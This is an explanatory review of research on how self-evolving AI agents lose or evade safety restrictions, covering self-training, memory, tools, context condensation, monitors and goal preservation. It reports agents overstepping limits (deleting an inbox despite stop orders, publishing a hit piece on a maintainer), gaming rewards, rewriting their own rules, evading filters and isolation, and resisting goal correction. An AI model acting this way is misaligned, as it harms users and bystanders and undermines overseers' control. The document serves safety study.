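In one example, an agent faces an endless row of switches. At each step, it turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values plus random noise. It doesn't know the values in advance. They come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on.

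Now suppose that the agent may use only the first M switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the average useful information behind its rewards can never exceed

M · log 2

which is M bits, because there are only 2ᴹ ways to set M switches. With 20 switches the limit is 20 bits, and even an agent that knew every value would earn only about 1.7 per step on average. An agent that starts with a few switches and gradually considers more can instead keep gaining useful information in proportion to time. (It has to go gradually. If it considered too many unfamiliar switches at once, it would turn on a lot of bad ones.)

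A safety restriction in this world might ban every tenth switch. Zhu and Van Roy don't consider this case, but their set-up implies that the agent would lose nothing. Infinitely many switches would remain, with values drawn from the same distribution, so the agent would face the same problem with the switches renumbered. The same is true of a rule that bans nine switches out of every ten, but a rule that permits only the first million switches would eventually stop all growth.

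The model understates the effect of restrictions because its switches are independent, so learning about a banned one never helps with the others. Real skills are connected. Wang and colleagues point out that microwave ovens came from people studying radar, not from people trying to heat food. A ban on radar, perhaps because of its military uses, might also have prevented the invention of the microwave oven.

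Experiments with Enhanced POET suggest that such connections are hard to foresee. The researchers picked 15 courses that it had solved and tried to solve them by training on them directly, or by starting on flat ground and gradually changing it into the target course. Both methods did far worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of a run. POET had reached those courses through others that nobody would have thought to include. A designer who removes a set of tasks therefore can't easily tell which later abilities depended on them.

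### New things in an old space, and new spaces

Some researchers would say that growth inside a fixed space isn't open-ended. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) sort novelty into variation, innovation and emergence, according to how much an observer's description of the system has to change. Variation fits the existing description, innovation requires a new type of thing or behaviour but no new concepts, and emergence requires a new concept.

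*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* calls the same three kinds exploratory, expansive and transformational, and illustrates them with simulated creatures. A limb of a new length is exploratory. The first creature with legs, in a world where all earlier creatures slithered, is expansive, and the first one that flies is transformational.

As *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains, Banzhaf and colleagues don't count a system as open-ended if it produces only variation, because it is exploring a space that somebody defined beforehand. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* does count it, because a fixed space can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. The second view is more useful for deciding on a restriction, since people who want an AI to keep making medical discoveries for a century don't need a guarantee that it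 will continue forever.

Whether something counts as a new type or a variation also depends on how an observer describes it to begin with. Many of Enhanced POET's landscapes are a new type to someone who describes courses by their stumps and gaps, but all of them are variations to someone who describes a course as a line with a height at each point.

A fixed restriction can permit all three kinds of novelty if its designers write it as a rule against certain outcomes. For example, if the rule forbids the simulated creatures from leaving the valley, they can still grow legs and wings. A closed list of permitted goals, however, could never include something nobody has a word for yet.

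Evolution offers some evidence that a restricted space need not run out of new things to learn. The laws of physics are a fixed restriction on every organism, but *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (2021) argues that organisms can still enlarge the space they explore, for example by exploiting a physical phenomenon they had not used before. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* adds that life has kept finding new forms for about four billion years, under largely unchanged physics and chemistry, with no clear sign of running out. However, nobody chose the laws of physics to rule out particular inventions, and harmful ones such as venom and plague have evolved under them.

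### The missing experiment

None of these experiments removed a harmful part of a rich space and measured the effect on the rest. Lim and colleagues' walking robot comes closest, since its repertoire was no smaller with the safety rule than without it. But the rule restricted where the robot could go, and a robot can still practise almost any way of walking within the permitted circle.

XLand would be a good place to do better. It has four shapes and three colours, so there are twelve kinds of object, and the experimenters could declare one of them, say the black pyramid, to be harmful. They would train one group of agents on all kinds of task and a second group on tasks in which nobody ever makes or holds a black pyramid. A third group would lose just as many tasks, picked at random, to show how much of any effect came from simply having fewer tasks. Each group would need the same computing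 power and several separate runs. (Bauer and colleagues trained only one agent for each setting in most of their comparisons.)

The test should include only permitted tasks, since the unrestricted agents will obviously be better with pyramids. If A(t) is the number of permitted tasks that a group can solve after training for time t, the cost of the restriction is

C(t) = A_unrestricted(t) − A_restricted(t)

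Suppose the unrestricted agents can solve 400, 600 and 800 tasks after one, two and three months. If the restricted agents can solve 350, 550 and 750, the restriction keeps them 50 tasks behind, but they improve at the same rate. If they can solve 350, 450 and 470, they are falling further behind and may soon stop improving. Only the second pattern would support the fear that a safety restriction ends growth.

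The unrestricted agents must still be improving when the experiment ends, or both groups will level off for the reasons that already slowed AdA. The experimenters could therefore keep drawing new tasks instead of using a fixed pool. They wouldn't run out, because even if the ban left only one in a thousand of XLand's tasks, about 10³⁷ would remain.

They should also vary how many of the permitted goals involve the banned object. In one version, no permitted goal would require making a black pyramid. In others, the shortest route to 10 or 50 per cent of the permitted goals would involve making one, so the restricted agents would need a longer route. This would show how quickly the agents' handicap grows when a ban removes useful steps as well as bad ends.

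The experiment would not show where real dangers lie on that scale. To find out, researchers would have to repeat it with a capable language-model system and a real subject. They could, for instance, withhold work on how viruses become more infectious and measure progress in the rest of medicine. Vaccine research might be set back badly while heart surgery was barely affected, so a single average for all of medicine could hide most of the lost progress.

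## Do restrictions stay in force when a system changes itself?

In XLand and POET, the limits on what an agent could learn were part of the simulator, so no agent could alter them. A self-evolving agent changes its own weights, memory, tools or instructions as it works. Restrictions set by trained values or written instructions are stored in those same parts, so the agent may weaken them while it learns something unrelated. A filter outside the agent avoids this problem as long as the agent can't access it.

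### A theorem about isolated agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that this weakening is unavoidable in some systems. They conclude from a theorem that a society of language-model agents that trains on its own output cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated from people and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time.

They represent safety as a probability distribution π* over everything the agents could write. It gives each text the probability it ought to have by human standards, though nobody needs to be able to write the distribution down. If Pₜ is the distribution of what the society actually produces in round t, its distance from safety is

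D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) · log(π*(z) / Pₜ(z))

where the sum runs over all texts z. The distance is zero if the two distributions match, and large if the agents hardly ever produce texts that they should produce often.

In each round the agents write N texts, perhaps after some selection of their own, and every agent then trains to make those texts more probable. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents in round t. Isolation means that the next state depends on human standards only through the present one:

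P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ)

The states then form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the step before:

π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

Human standards shaped the agents' original training and have no further influence. A standard result called the data processing inequality applies to any chain like this:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about human standards from the agents' state. Similarly, if someone copying a recipe leaves out the warning to boil the beans, nobody who gets the recipe later can restore the warning from the copy they received.

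The inequality shows that the information can't grow, but not that it shrinks. Wang and colleagues use a sampling argument to show that it does. If a kind of safe behaviour has probability p, the chance that none of N texts contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 texts per round, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 37 per cent of rounds. For example, an agent that rarely discusses medical emergencies will often go a whole round without telling anyone to call an ambulance, so that round's training does nothing to maintain the habit.

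### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality allows the information to stay the same. A society that kept an unaltered copy of its original rules from round to round would lose none of that information. Information about the rules is also different from obedience to them. An agent that did the opposite of what every rule required would reveal as much about the rules as one that followed them.

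To get from missing samples to actual decay, Wang and colleagues add an assumption. If a round contains nothing similar to behaviour A, they assume that the expected probability of A afterwards is at most

(1 − η) · Pₜ(A) + r

where η is a fixed fraction and r a remainder. This is plausible, but they don't derive it, and it covers only the rounds in which A is missing.

If a very simple learner copies the frequencies in its latest sample, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 falls to zero in 37 per cent of rounds and at least doubles in another 26 per cent. On average, its probability doesn't change. The behaviour will probably still vanish eventually, because it can't come back from zero, but rare unsafe behaviours vanish in the same way. Sampling by itself therefore makes the society's output less varied without making it more harmful on average. For the average harm to rise, something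 else has to favour harmful output, such as a reward that is easier to get with careless answers.

The distance D also treats lost variety as lost safety. Suppose a safe agent should say "hello" half the time and "good morning" the other half. An agent that says "hello" 99 per cent of the time and "good morning" 1 per cent has a distance of 2.3 bits. An agent that uses each greeting 45 per cent of the time and threatens people the remaining 10 per cent has a distance of only 0.15 bits, so it is much safer by this measure.

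Wang and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable in their introduction, but their assumptions support only the weaker claim in their formal corollary, that isolated self-evolution "typically" leads to this loss.

The theorem does not apply if people install a fixed filter outside the society, such as a program that removes harmful texts before each round of training. The program carries information about human standards and affects the agents' next state, so the society no longer meets the isolation condition, even if nobody ever updates the program. Wang and colleagues propose such a verifier as their first remedy. It could apply hard-coded rules or have people review a sample of the texts, though they warn that hard-coded rules will miss new kinds of danger. They also suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and returning to an earlier version if they have drifted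 too far.

### Twenty rounds and a social network

Wang and colleagues tested two small societies of agents built from the language model Qwen3-8B. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them, and the results helped train the questioner. In the second, the agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Across 20 rounds, the researchers gave both societies 50 harmful requests, combined with a standard attack on safety training, and scored the harm in the replies from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

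In the first society, the average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The second society lost its resistance to the attack more slowly, but lost more accuracy on a test of 817 factual questions. These declines are real, but a starting score of 3.6 suggests that the attack already got past most of the model's restrictions before any evolution. The experiment had no comparison society with an outside filter or human feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the declines.

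Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and began writing its doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents objected at first, but later ones went along with it and added details. Another agent answered a call for AIs to go on strike by repeating the same bland compliment about software architecture.

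Wang and colleagues describe Moltbook as open-ended in one place and closed in another, but it isn't closed in the sense the theorem requires. The agents have human operators who can change their instructions or replace the models behind them, and Wang and colleagues themselves report that a user posted the call for a strike. They also don't describe any agent training on the posts, which is how safety decays in their proof. The threads therefore don't confirm the theorem. They are good examples of agents failing to correct one another, but they were selected, and some of the agents may have been role-playing.

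### Four ways to misevolve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader set of experiments, which measured agents before and after they changed themselves. The experiments tested for what the paper calls "misevolution", self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves. One was Absolute Zero, which alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them, and so is close to an autotelic agent. Every model that had trained on data it generated itself gave fewer safe responses afterwards. When they repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested it every ten, its safety declined gradually, though the data it generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer also stopped refusing harmful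 instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Memory can have a similar effect even if the model's weights never change. A programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes in front of it, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. (In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced what the request was after.)

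Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds please customers. In a related test, the researchers gave seven leading models records of past cases in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. Several of the models then took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of new cases, whereas none did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records, the test shows how strongly a misleading memory can influence an agent, but not how often agents acquire one.

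The tests of tools are weaker evidence that restrictions decay. In these tests, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then reused it for a job with a security risk. Across eight models, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. But the tests did not compare them with agents that wrote a new tool for the second job, which might have acted unsafely just as often.

The workflow experiment is the most instructive because the model didn't change and the new workflow looked harmless. An automatic search for the workflow that made an agent best at programming produced one in which the model answers three times and a final step chooses among the answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which could be the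 more harmful one.

A short calculation suggests that this explains nearly all of the drop. If each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, the chance that all three are refusals is

0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent

If the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the refusal rate would therefore be 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent the experimenters measured. The workflow gave the model three chances to comply, but the model was still as likely to refuse on each attempt, so someone who inspected only the model would find its restriction intact.

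Shao and colleagues tried three simple remedies, which helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Adding a safety reminder to the final step of the workflow raised the refusal rate at that step from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

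### How much self-evolution is to blame

An agent that fails after changing itself might have failed anyway. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Shao and colleagues in *SEABENCH*, so they compare each evolving agent with a copy that can't change itself. Both work as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files. The evolving agent first does five ordinary tasks and may use the feedback to revise its instruction files, memory procedures or tools. The experimenters then block further changes and give both agents five tasks that test safety.

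In the main result, the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. The twins failed none partly because the experimenters chose tests that the twins passed, then revised them in search of cases where only the evolving agent failed. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that they tried. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 per cent, and the twins failed 833, or 24 per cent.

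Self-evolution therefore made failures more common, but the twins, which did not evolve, still had three quarters as many. The difference of 8 percentage points may overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the search favoured tests that the evolving agent was likely to fail. The evolving agents completed more of the test tasks (47 per cent against 36), which gives their owners a good reason to leave self-evolution on.

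The failure rate depended on which part of itself the agent could change. Agents failed 56 per cent of the selected tests when they revised their tools, 39 per cent when they revised their instruction files and 37 per cent when they revised their memory. One agent rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only if asked. In the instruction files, the original safety notice was often still at the top but no longer had any force, because the agent had added a rule about what to do "always" and followed that instead.

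Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, to try to stop harmful replies. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures due to changed instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those due to changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless while the fault is in the tool it calls. Any outside check that reads only the reasoning can miss the same failures, however long it stays in force.

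### Rules that drop out of memory

An agent may also lose a restriction without learning anything. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks condenses the history when it gets too long. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the condensed version leaves out the limits on what the agent may do.

They ran five models as agents in simulated workplaces, with jobs such as sorting email or restoring a faulty website. Every job was legitimate, and the agent could always finish or stop safely without breaking a rule. In the first study, they varied whether the agent could still see its constraints and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. Each row of the table covers 300 runs.

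| Constraints visible to the agent | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

In ten other kinds of job, agents without their constraints broke them in 62 per cent of 250 runs. With the constraints restored and everything else the same, there were no violations in another 250 runs. The experimenters then compared three versions of the agents' history in four jobs with high failure rates. Agents never broke a rule when they had the full history or a condensed one that kept the rules. When the condensed history left the rules out, 87 per cent of runs ended in a violation.

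It isn't surprising that agents break rules they can't see. An employee who has never heard that a refund needs the manager's approval may well issue one. Ying and colleagues removed the constraints on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary condensing removes them. Condensing did no harm when it preserved the rules, which makes this one of the easier failures to prevent. Software could keep the rules in a separate file and copy them back in every time it condenses the history.

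Agents in the first study still broke visible rules in 9.3 per cent of the runs where they had the chance. The 250 runs without a violation do not rule out occasional violations, since an agent that broke a rule in one of every 100 runs on average would have an 8 per cent chance of completing 250 runs without breaking one.

In the runs where the forbidden action was impossible, the two zeros in the table follow from the set-up. The experimenters counted only violations that had a real effect, and these agents had no way to cause one. But this inability is also the advantage of an outside restriction, which works equally well whether or not the agent remembers the rule.

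### The inbox

The best-known case is the email incident that Sheth and colleagues cite, in which an OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to ask first. It happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's history.

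Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete emails. Yue doesn't give the number of deleted emails in her posts. "Entire" may be an exaggeration, because the commands in her screenshot targeted messages from before 15 February that weren't on a list to keep.

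The explanation is also Yue's own. It fits well with what Ying and colleagues found but doesn't account for everything. The screenshot shows her telling the agent to stop three times in about two minutes while it kept deleting. Those messages were new, so the agent can't have lost them when it condensed the earlier history, and she doesn't explain in her posts why they had no effect. She stopped the agent by running to the computer and using a control outside the agent, which didn't depend on its cooperation.

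### An agent that could edit its own character

In the same month, another OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. Using the account crabby-rathbun, the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

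Shambaugh's own account, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), traces the agent's activity over 59 hours. The agent worked at regular intervals day and night and published the post eight hours into that period, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. He could not tell whether its operator had told it to retaliate or whether it had come to do so by editing its own goals.

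The second possibility is realistic because of how OpenClaw works. An agent's character comes from a text file, and the standard version, quoted by The Decoder, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Any restriction in that file lasts until the agent decides to rewrite it, which an agent that chooses to preserve its goals may never do. Sheth and colleagues describe a nightly job that used similar access to add instructions to an agent's own configuration.

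The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment, Shambaugh reports in *The Operator Came Forward*. Shambaugh still thinks the agent most likely wrote the post on its own, and according to Slashdot he puts the chance that a person was posing as the agent at 5 per cent. His estimate is a reasonable guess, but without a full history of the character file nobody can show that self-editing caused the attack.

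The operator did restrict the agent from outside, by running it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect the operator's personal data. Nothing suggests that this failed. But it protected only the operator, and the agent was still free to publish a blog post.

### Anchoring part of the model

Designers can't always put a restriction outside the parts of a system that change. An agent's willingness to follow rules comes from its weights, so designers who let the agent retrain itself have to protect that willingness within the weights. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) proposes finding the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests and holding it steady while the rest learns.

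Their method first breaks the model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. It then looks for the features that do most to make a refusal more likely when the model reads a harmful request. This "safety circuit" S contains less than 2 per cent of all the features. As the model trains itself, the method subtracts a penalty from the usual training score whenever those features drift from their original behaviour:

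score = task score − λ · Σ D(fᵢ(θ₀) ‖ fᵢ(θ))

The sum runs over the features i in S. Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the current ones, and λ for the strength of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three small models with two methods of self-training, one of them Absolute Zero. Without the penalty, the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 96–99 per cent to about 70–75 per cent after 500 steps. With the penalty, they still refused more than 95 per cent, and their abilities improved about as much as without it. In one run of 5,000 steps, a model refused 95.8 per cent with the penalty and 61.2 per cent without it. Rewarding the models for safe answers instead preserved fewer refusals and slowed learning.

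These are the strongest results for any remedy in this area, but they cover one behaviour in fairly small models. The circuit is also only part of what makes a model refuse. When Liu and colleagues switched it off completely in one model, refusals fell from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, so other parts of the model must account for much of the behaviour. Protection had a price too. At the setting they recommend, the model wrongly refused up to 18 per cent of harmless requests. (They give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, which makes it hard to know which setting produced the main results.)

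They also prove that if the total drift of the features, averaged over requests, is at most ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most

C · √ε

for some constant C. If C were 1, a drift of 0.01 could change the refusal rate by up to 10 percentage points. But the proof doesn't show that the drift will stay small. The penalty only discourages it, and a large enough gain in the task score could outweigh the penalty.

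The circuit is inside the model, but the penalty that protects it is part of the training program, so an agent that could rewrite that program could remove the penalty. Anchoring also wouldn't have helped with the programming agent and its notes or the workflow that answered three times, because the weights didn't change in either case.

### Inside and outside

The evidence favours placing restrictions outside the parts of a system that change. Self-training weakened trained refusals, and agents' notes, tools and workflows bypassed them. Written rules worked fairly well while the agent could see them, but failed when they dropped out of its memory or when it followed rules it had written itself instead. Agents with no means of carrying out a forbidden action never did so, and Yue could still stop her agent at the computer when it ignored her messages.

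This comparison is indirect, because nobody appears to have put the same rule in different places and measured how long it lasted. That experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a rule such as "never send money without approval" into one group of agents, write it into the instruction files of a second, and build it into the payment software for a third. They would then let all three groups improve themselves for several thousand rounds and regularly test whether the rule still held. The rule would probably hold best in the third group, but the size of the gap would show how much protection designers lose when they can't build a rule into software.

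Simple software checks often can't enforce a restriction. Payment software can require a signature, but no simple program can recognise every unkind blog post or misleading piece of medical advice. A check that uses another language model can cover more, but it makes errors. Das and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed 23 harmful replies. The agent's trained values then have to prevent whatever the check misses.

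A restriction enforced from outside an agent must also stay out of the agent's reach. Ying and colleagues cite tests and real cases in which agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and a more capable agent will probably find more ways to do this. The virtual machine, the payment software and the training program therefore all need protection from the agent, or it could change them when it changes itself.

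Designers can protect the inner restrictions somewhat by controlling how the agent changes. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each modification before it takes effect, keeping a permanent record of every modification, and being able to restore an earlier version. The tests also have to compare the agent with the original, because reviewers who look only at the latest change can miss a slow drift. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the refusal rate of unprotected models fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps. The average drop per step was at most 0.1 points, which is less than the roughly 0.2 points that one of the 520 test requests counts for.

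## Does a fixed restriction keep its meaning, and can it be checked?

A restriction can stop excluding what its designers wanted to exclude, even if it remains in force, its wording stays the same, and the agent can't alter it. Designers write restrictions in terms of the world as they understand it and the methods they know about. An agent that keeps learning may come to describe the world in other terms, or discover a method that the wording doesn't cover.

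### When an agent's concepts change

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early account of how new concepts can undo a goal. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to decide what its goal now refers to before it can plan.

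The paper's remedy is to translate the new model into the old one. For each state s of the new model, a program estimates the probability φ(r | s) that s corresponds to state r of the old model. The agent then values the new state at

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

where the sum runs over the old states. The program chooses these probabilities, and a similar translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

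In a small test, an agent had the goal of standing at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it modeled as four squares. It then switched to a model with five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program correctly matched the ends of the corridor in the old model to those in the new one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

A ban on one of the inner squares would have survived less well. The program matched the new middle square to the old second square with a probability of 50.3 per cent, and to the old third square with a probability of 49.6 per cent. If the designers had given the second square a value of −1, the agent would now value the second square at −1 and the middle one at about −0.5. But if they had banned the second square because of a loose floorboard, the board would be under only one of those two squares, and the translation can't show which, because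 neither model includes floorboards.

The method also works only for simple models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc says it takes too much computation for large ones. A goal defined through the agent's sensors would not need translation, because the sensors stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because sensor readings only stand in for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them. For example, an agent whose camera must never show the second square could obey the rule by covering the camera.

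### A ban on private records

A restriction can lose its meaning in a more ordinary way when the agent gains an ability. For example, an insurance company might have an agent that sets its own goals and a filter that blocks any goal involving private medical records. At first the filter protects customers well, because the agent has no other way to find out who is ill. Later the agent learns to work out who is ill by combining public information, such as an entry in a charity run, a question on a forum or a photograph taken near a clinic.

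Suppose that 1 per cent of customers have a certain illness, and that each public clue is ten times as common among people who have it as among people who don't. If the clues are independent, the odds that a customer with n clues has the illness are

(1 / 99) · 10ⁿ

One clue raises the probability from 1 to 9 per cent, two raise it to 50, three to 91 and four to 99. An agent that could use only one clue at a time posed little threat to anyone's privacy, but one that can combine four knows nearly as much as it would from reading the records, without ever having had a goal that involved them.

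The designers wanted to protect certain facts, and they wrote a rule about records because, at the time, protecting the records protected the facts. Even a filter that interpreted every sentence correctly would let the agent study public posts, because doing so doesn't involve the records. This failure is therefore different from that of the word filter that banned "water" and missed "irrigate the seedlings".

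They could ban all conclusions about a customer's health instead. The agent would then have to ignore a customer who mentions her diagnosis and asks for help with a claim. A ban on inferring *private* facts would be closer to what they want, but somebody would have to define "private", and whether a fact is private depends on who already knows it and what the person has agreed to.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

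The agent might find the gap by accident while learning something else, but it is much more likely to find it if it has a reason to want the facts. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why with the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They then ban all forcible drugging by machines, so it plans to pay humans to do it. Each time, the AI makes the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will.

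The insurance company could have the same problem if it rewarded its agent for predicting claims. Suppose opening the records earns the agent 100 points, inferring illnesses from public posts 97, buying the facts from a data broker 95, and asking customers for permission 60. If the company bans opening the records and then bans the inferences, the agent goes to the broker and still earns 95 points. The company would need a third ban before the agent asked anyone's permission, even if these were the only four methods.

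The argument holds only if the system is searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the possibilities are too complicated for anyone to list all the close substitutes, and the designers cannot define exactly what they want. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses works because people can check that no other square does the same job.

In the article's comments, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees that patching a goal with penalties looks hopeless, but doubts that sensible developers would try it. Yudkowsky suspects that more promising designs would also end up maximizing something. Christiano's doubt is reasonable about AI in general, but it gives little reassurance to designers who plan to patch an agent's goals by blocking unwelcome ones as they notice them.

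Novelty search can favour results at the edge of a ban even though it has no objective that would make it prefer a close substitute for a banned result. It rewards distance from neighbours, and a result at the edge has neighbours on only one side. Suppose robots have stopped at points 0.1 apart along a line, and a ban covers everything to the left of the leftmost robot. If the novelty score is the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, a robot in the middle scores (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.10, while the leftmost robot scores (0.1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.15. The search will therefore favour candidates that only just avoid the ban, where a badly drawn boundary matters most.

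Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do, because a list of what it may not do will always have gaps. But a list of permitted actions shuts out new goals, and its entries can change their meaning as the AI becomes more capable. For example, "summarise public posts" is harmless when the AI can only shorten them. Once it can infer medical conditions from the posts, the same entry permits a one-line summary such as "probably has diabetes".

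### Whether an agent would guard its own restriction

Some researchers expect capable agents to protect their goals, which could help preserve a restriction that an agent valued. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, because an agent judges any change by its current goals. For example, an agent that loves books can foresee that it would burn them if it changed its goals to favor book-burning, and its current goals rate that outcome as terrible. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) allows three exceptions: when the utility function refers to itself, when it takes up too much storage, and when the agent changes it to make a threat of retaliation believable.

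In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the argument also depends on how an agent evaluates changes to itself. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each move. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, for example, that the agent now averages a reward of 0.5 per move and would average 0.01 if it stopped caring about chess. Suppose it also discounts future reward by a factor of γ = 0.9 per move. A steady reward of r per move is then worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

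| Kind of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will play as well as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for worse play | 5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident, and the realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal for that function, at least in situations the agent actually reaches. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The agent could still deceive itself in other ways, for example by altering the chess program to report wins that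 never happened.

If the ban on private records were part of a realistic agent's utility function, the agent would preserve it as written, including its failure to cover inferences from public posts. Everitt and colleagues find that realistic agents resist correction of a badly specified goal, so the agent would also resist if the designers tried to extend the ban to those inferences. Goal preservation would therefore help keep the restriction in force but make it harder to repair once it had lost its meaning.

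An autotelic agent may have no fixed utility function to preserve. If its one lasting aim is to keep learning, the argument implies that it will protect that aim, and will protect a ban only to the extent that the ban helps it learn. Omohundro expects agents to acquire consistent utility functions anyway, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. But an agent can become consistent in many ways, including by dropping an inconvenient restriction. The agents that wrote themselves new instructions and then ignored their old safety notices behaved more like the ignorant agent than the realistic one.

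A filter outside the agent is not one of the agent's goals, so the agent has no reason to keep it and may have a strong reason to get around it. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat barriers as problems to solve, for instance by building a second program to do what the barrier prevents. The filter's advantage is that people can rewrite it without changing the agent's goals, if they notice the gap in it.

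### What undecidability rules out

Designers would like to find gaps in advance, but no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever do what they want to prevent. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

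Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the idea behind the proof. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect safety checker. An opponent can write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code, then misbehaves if the code passes and behaves well if it fails, so the checker is wrong either way.

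The theorem applies only to what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. A program can therefore check whether an agent's software includes a tool for opening medical records, but no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever work out who is ill.

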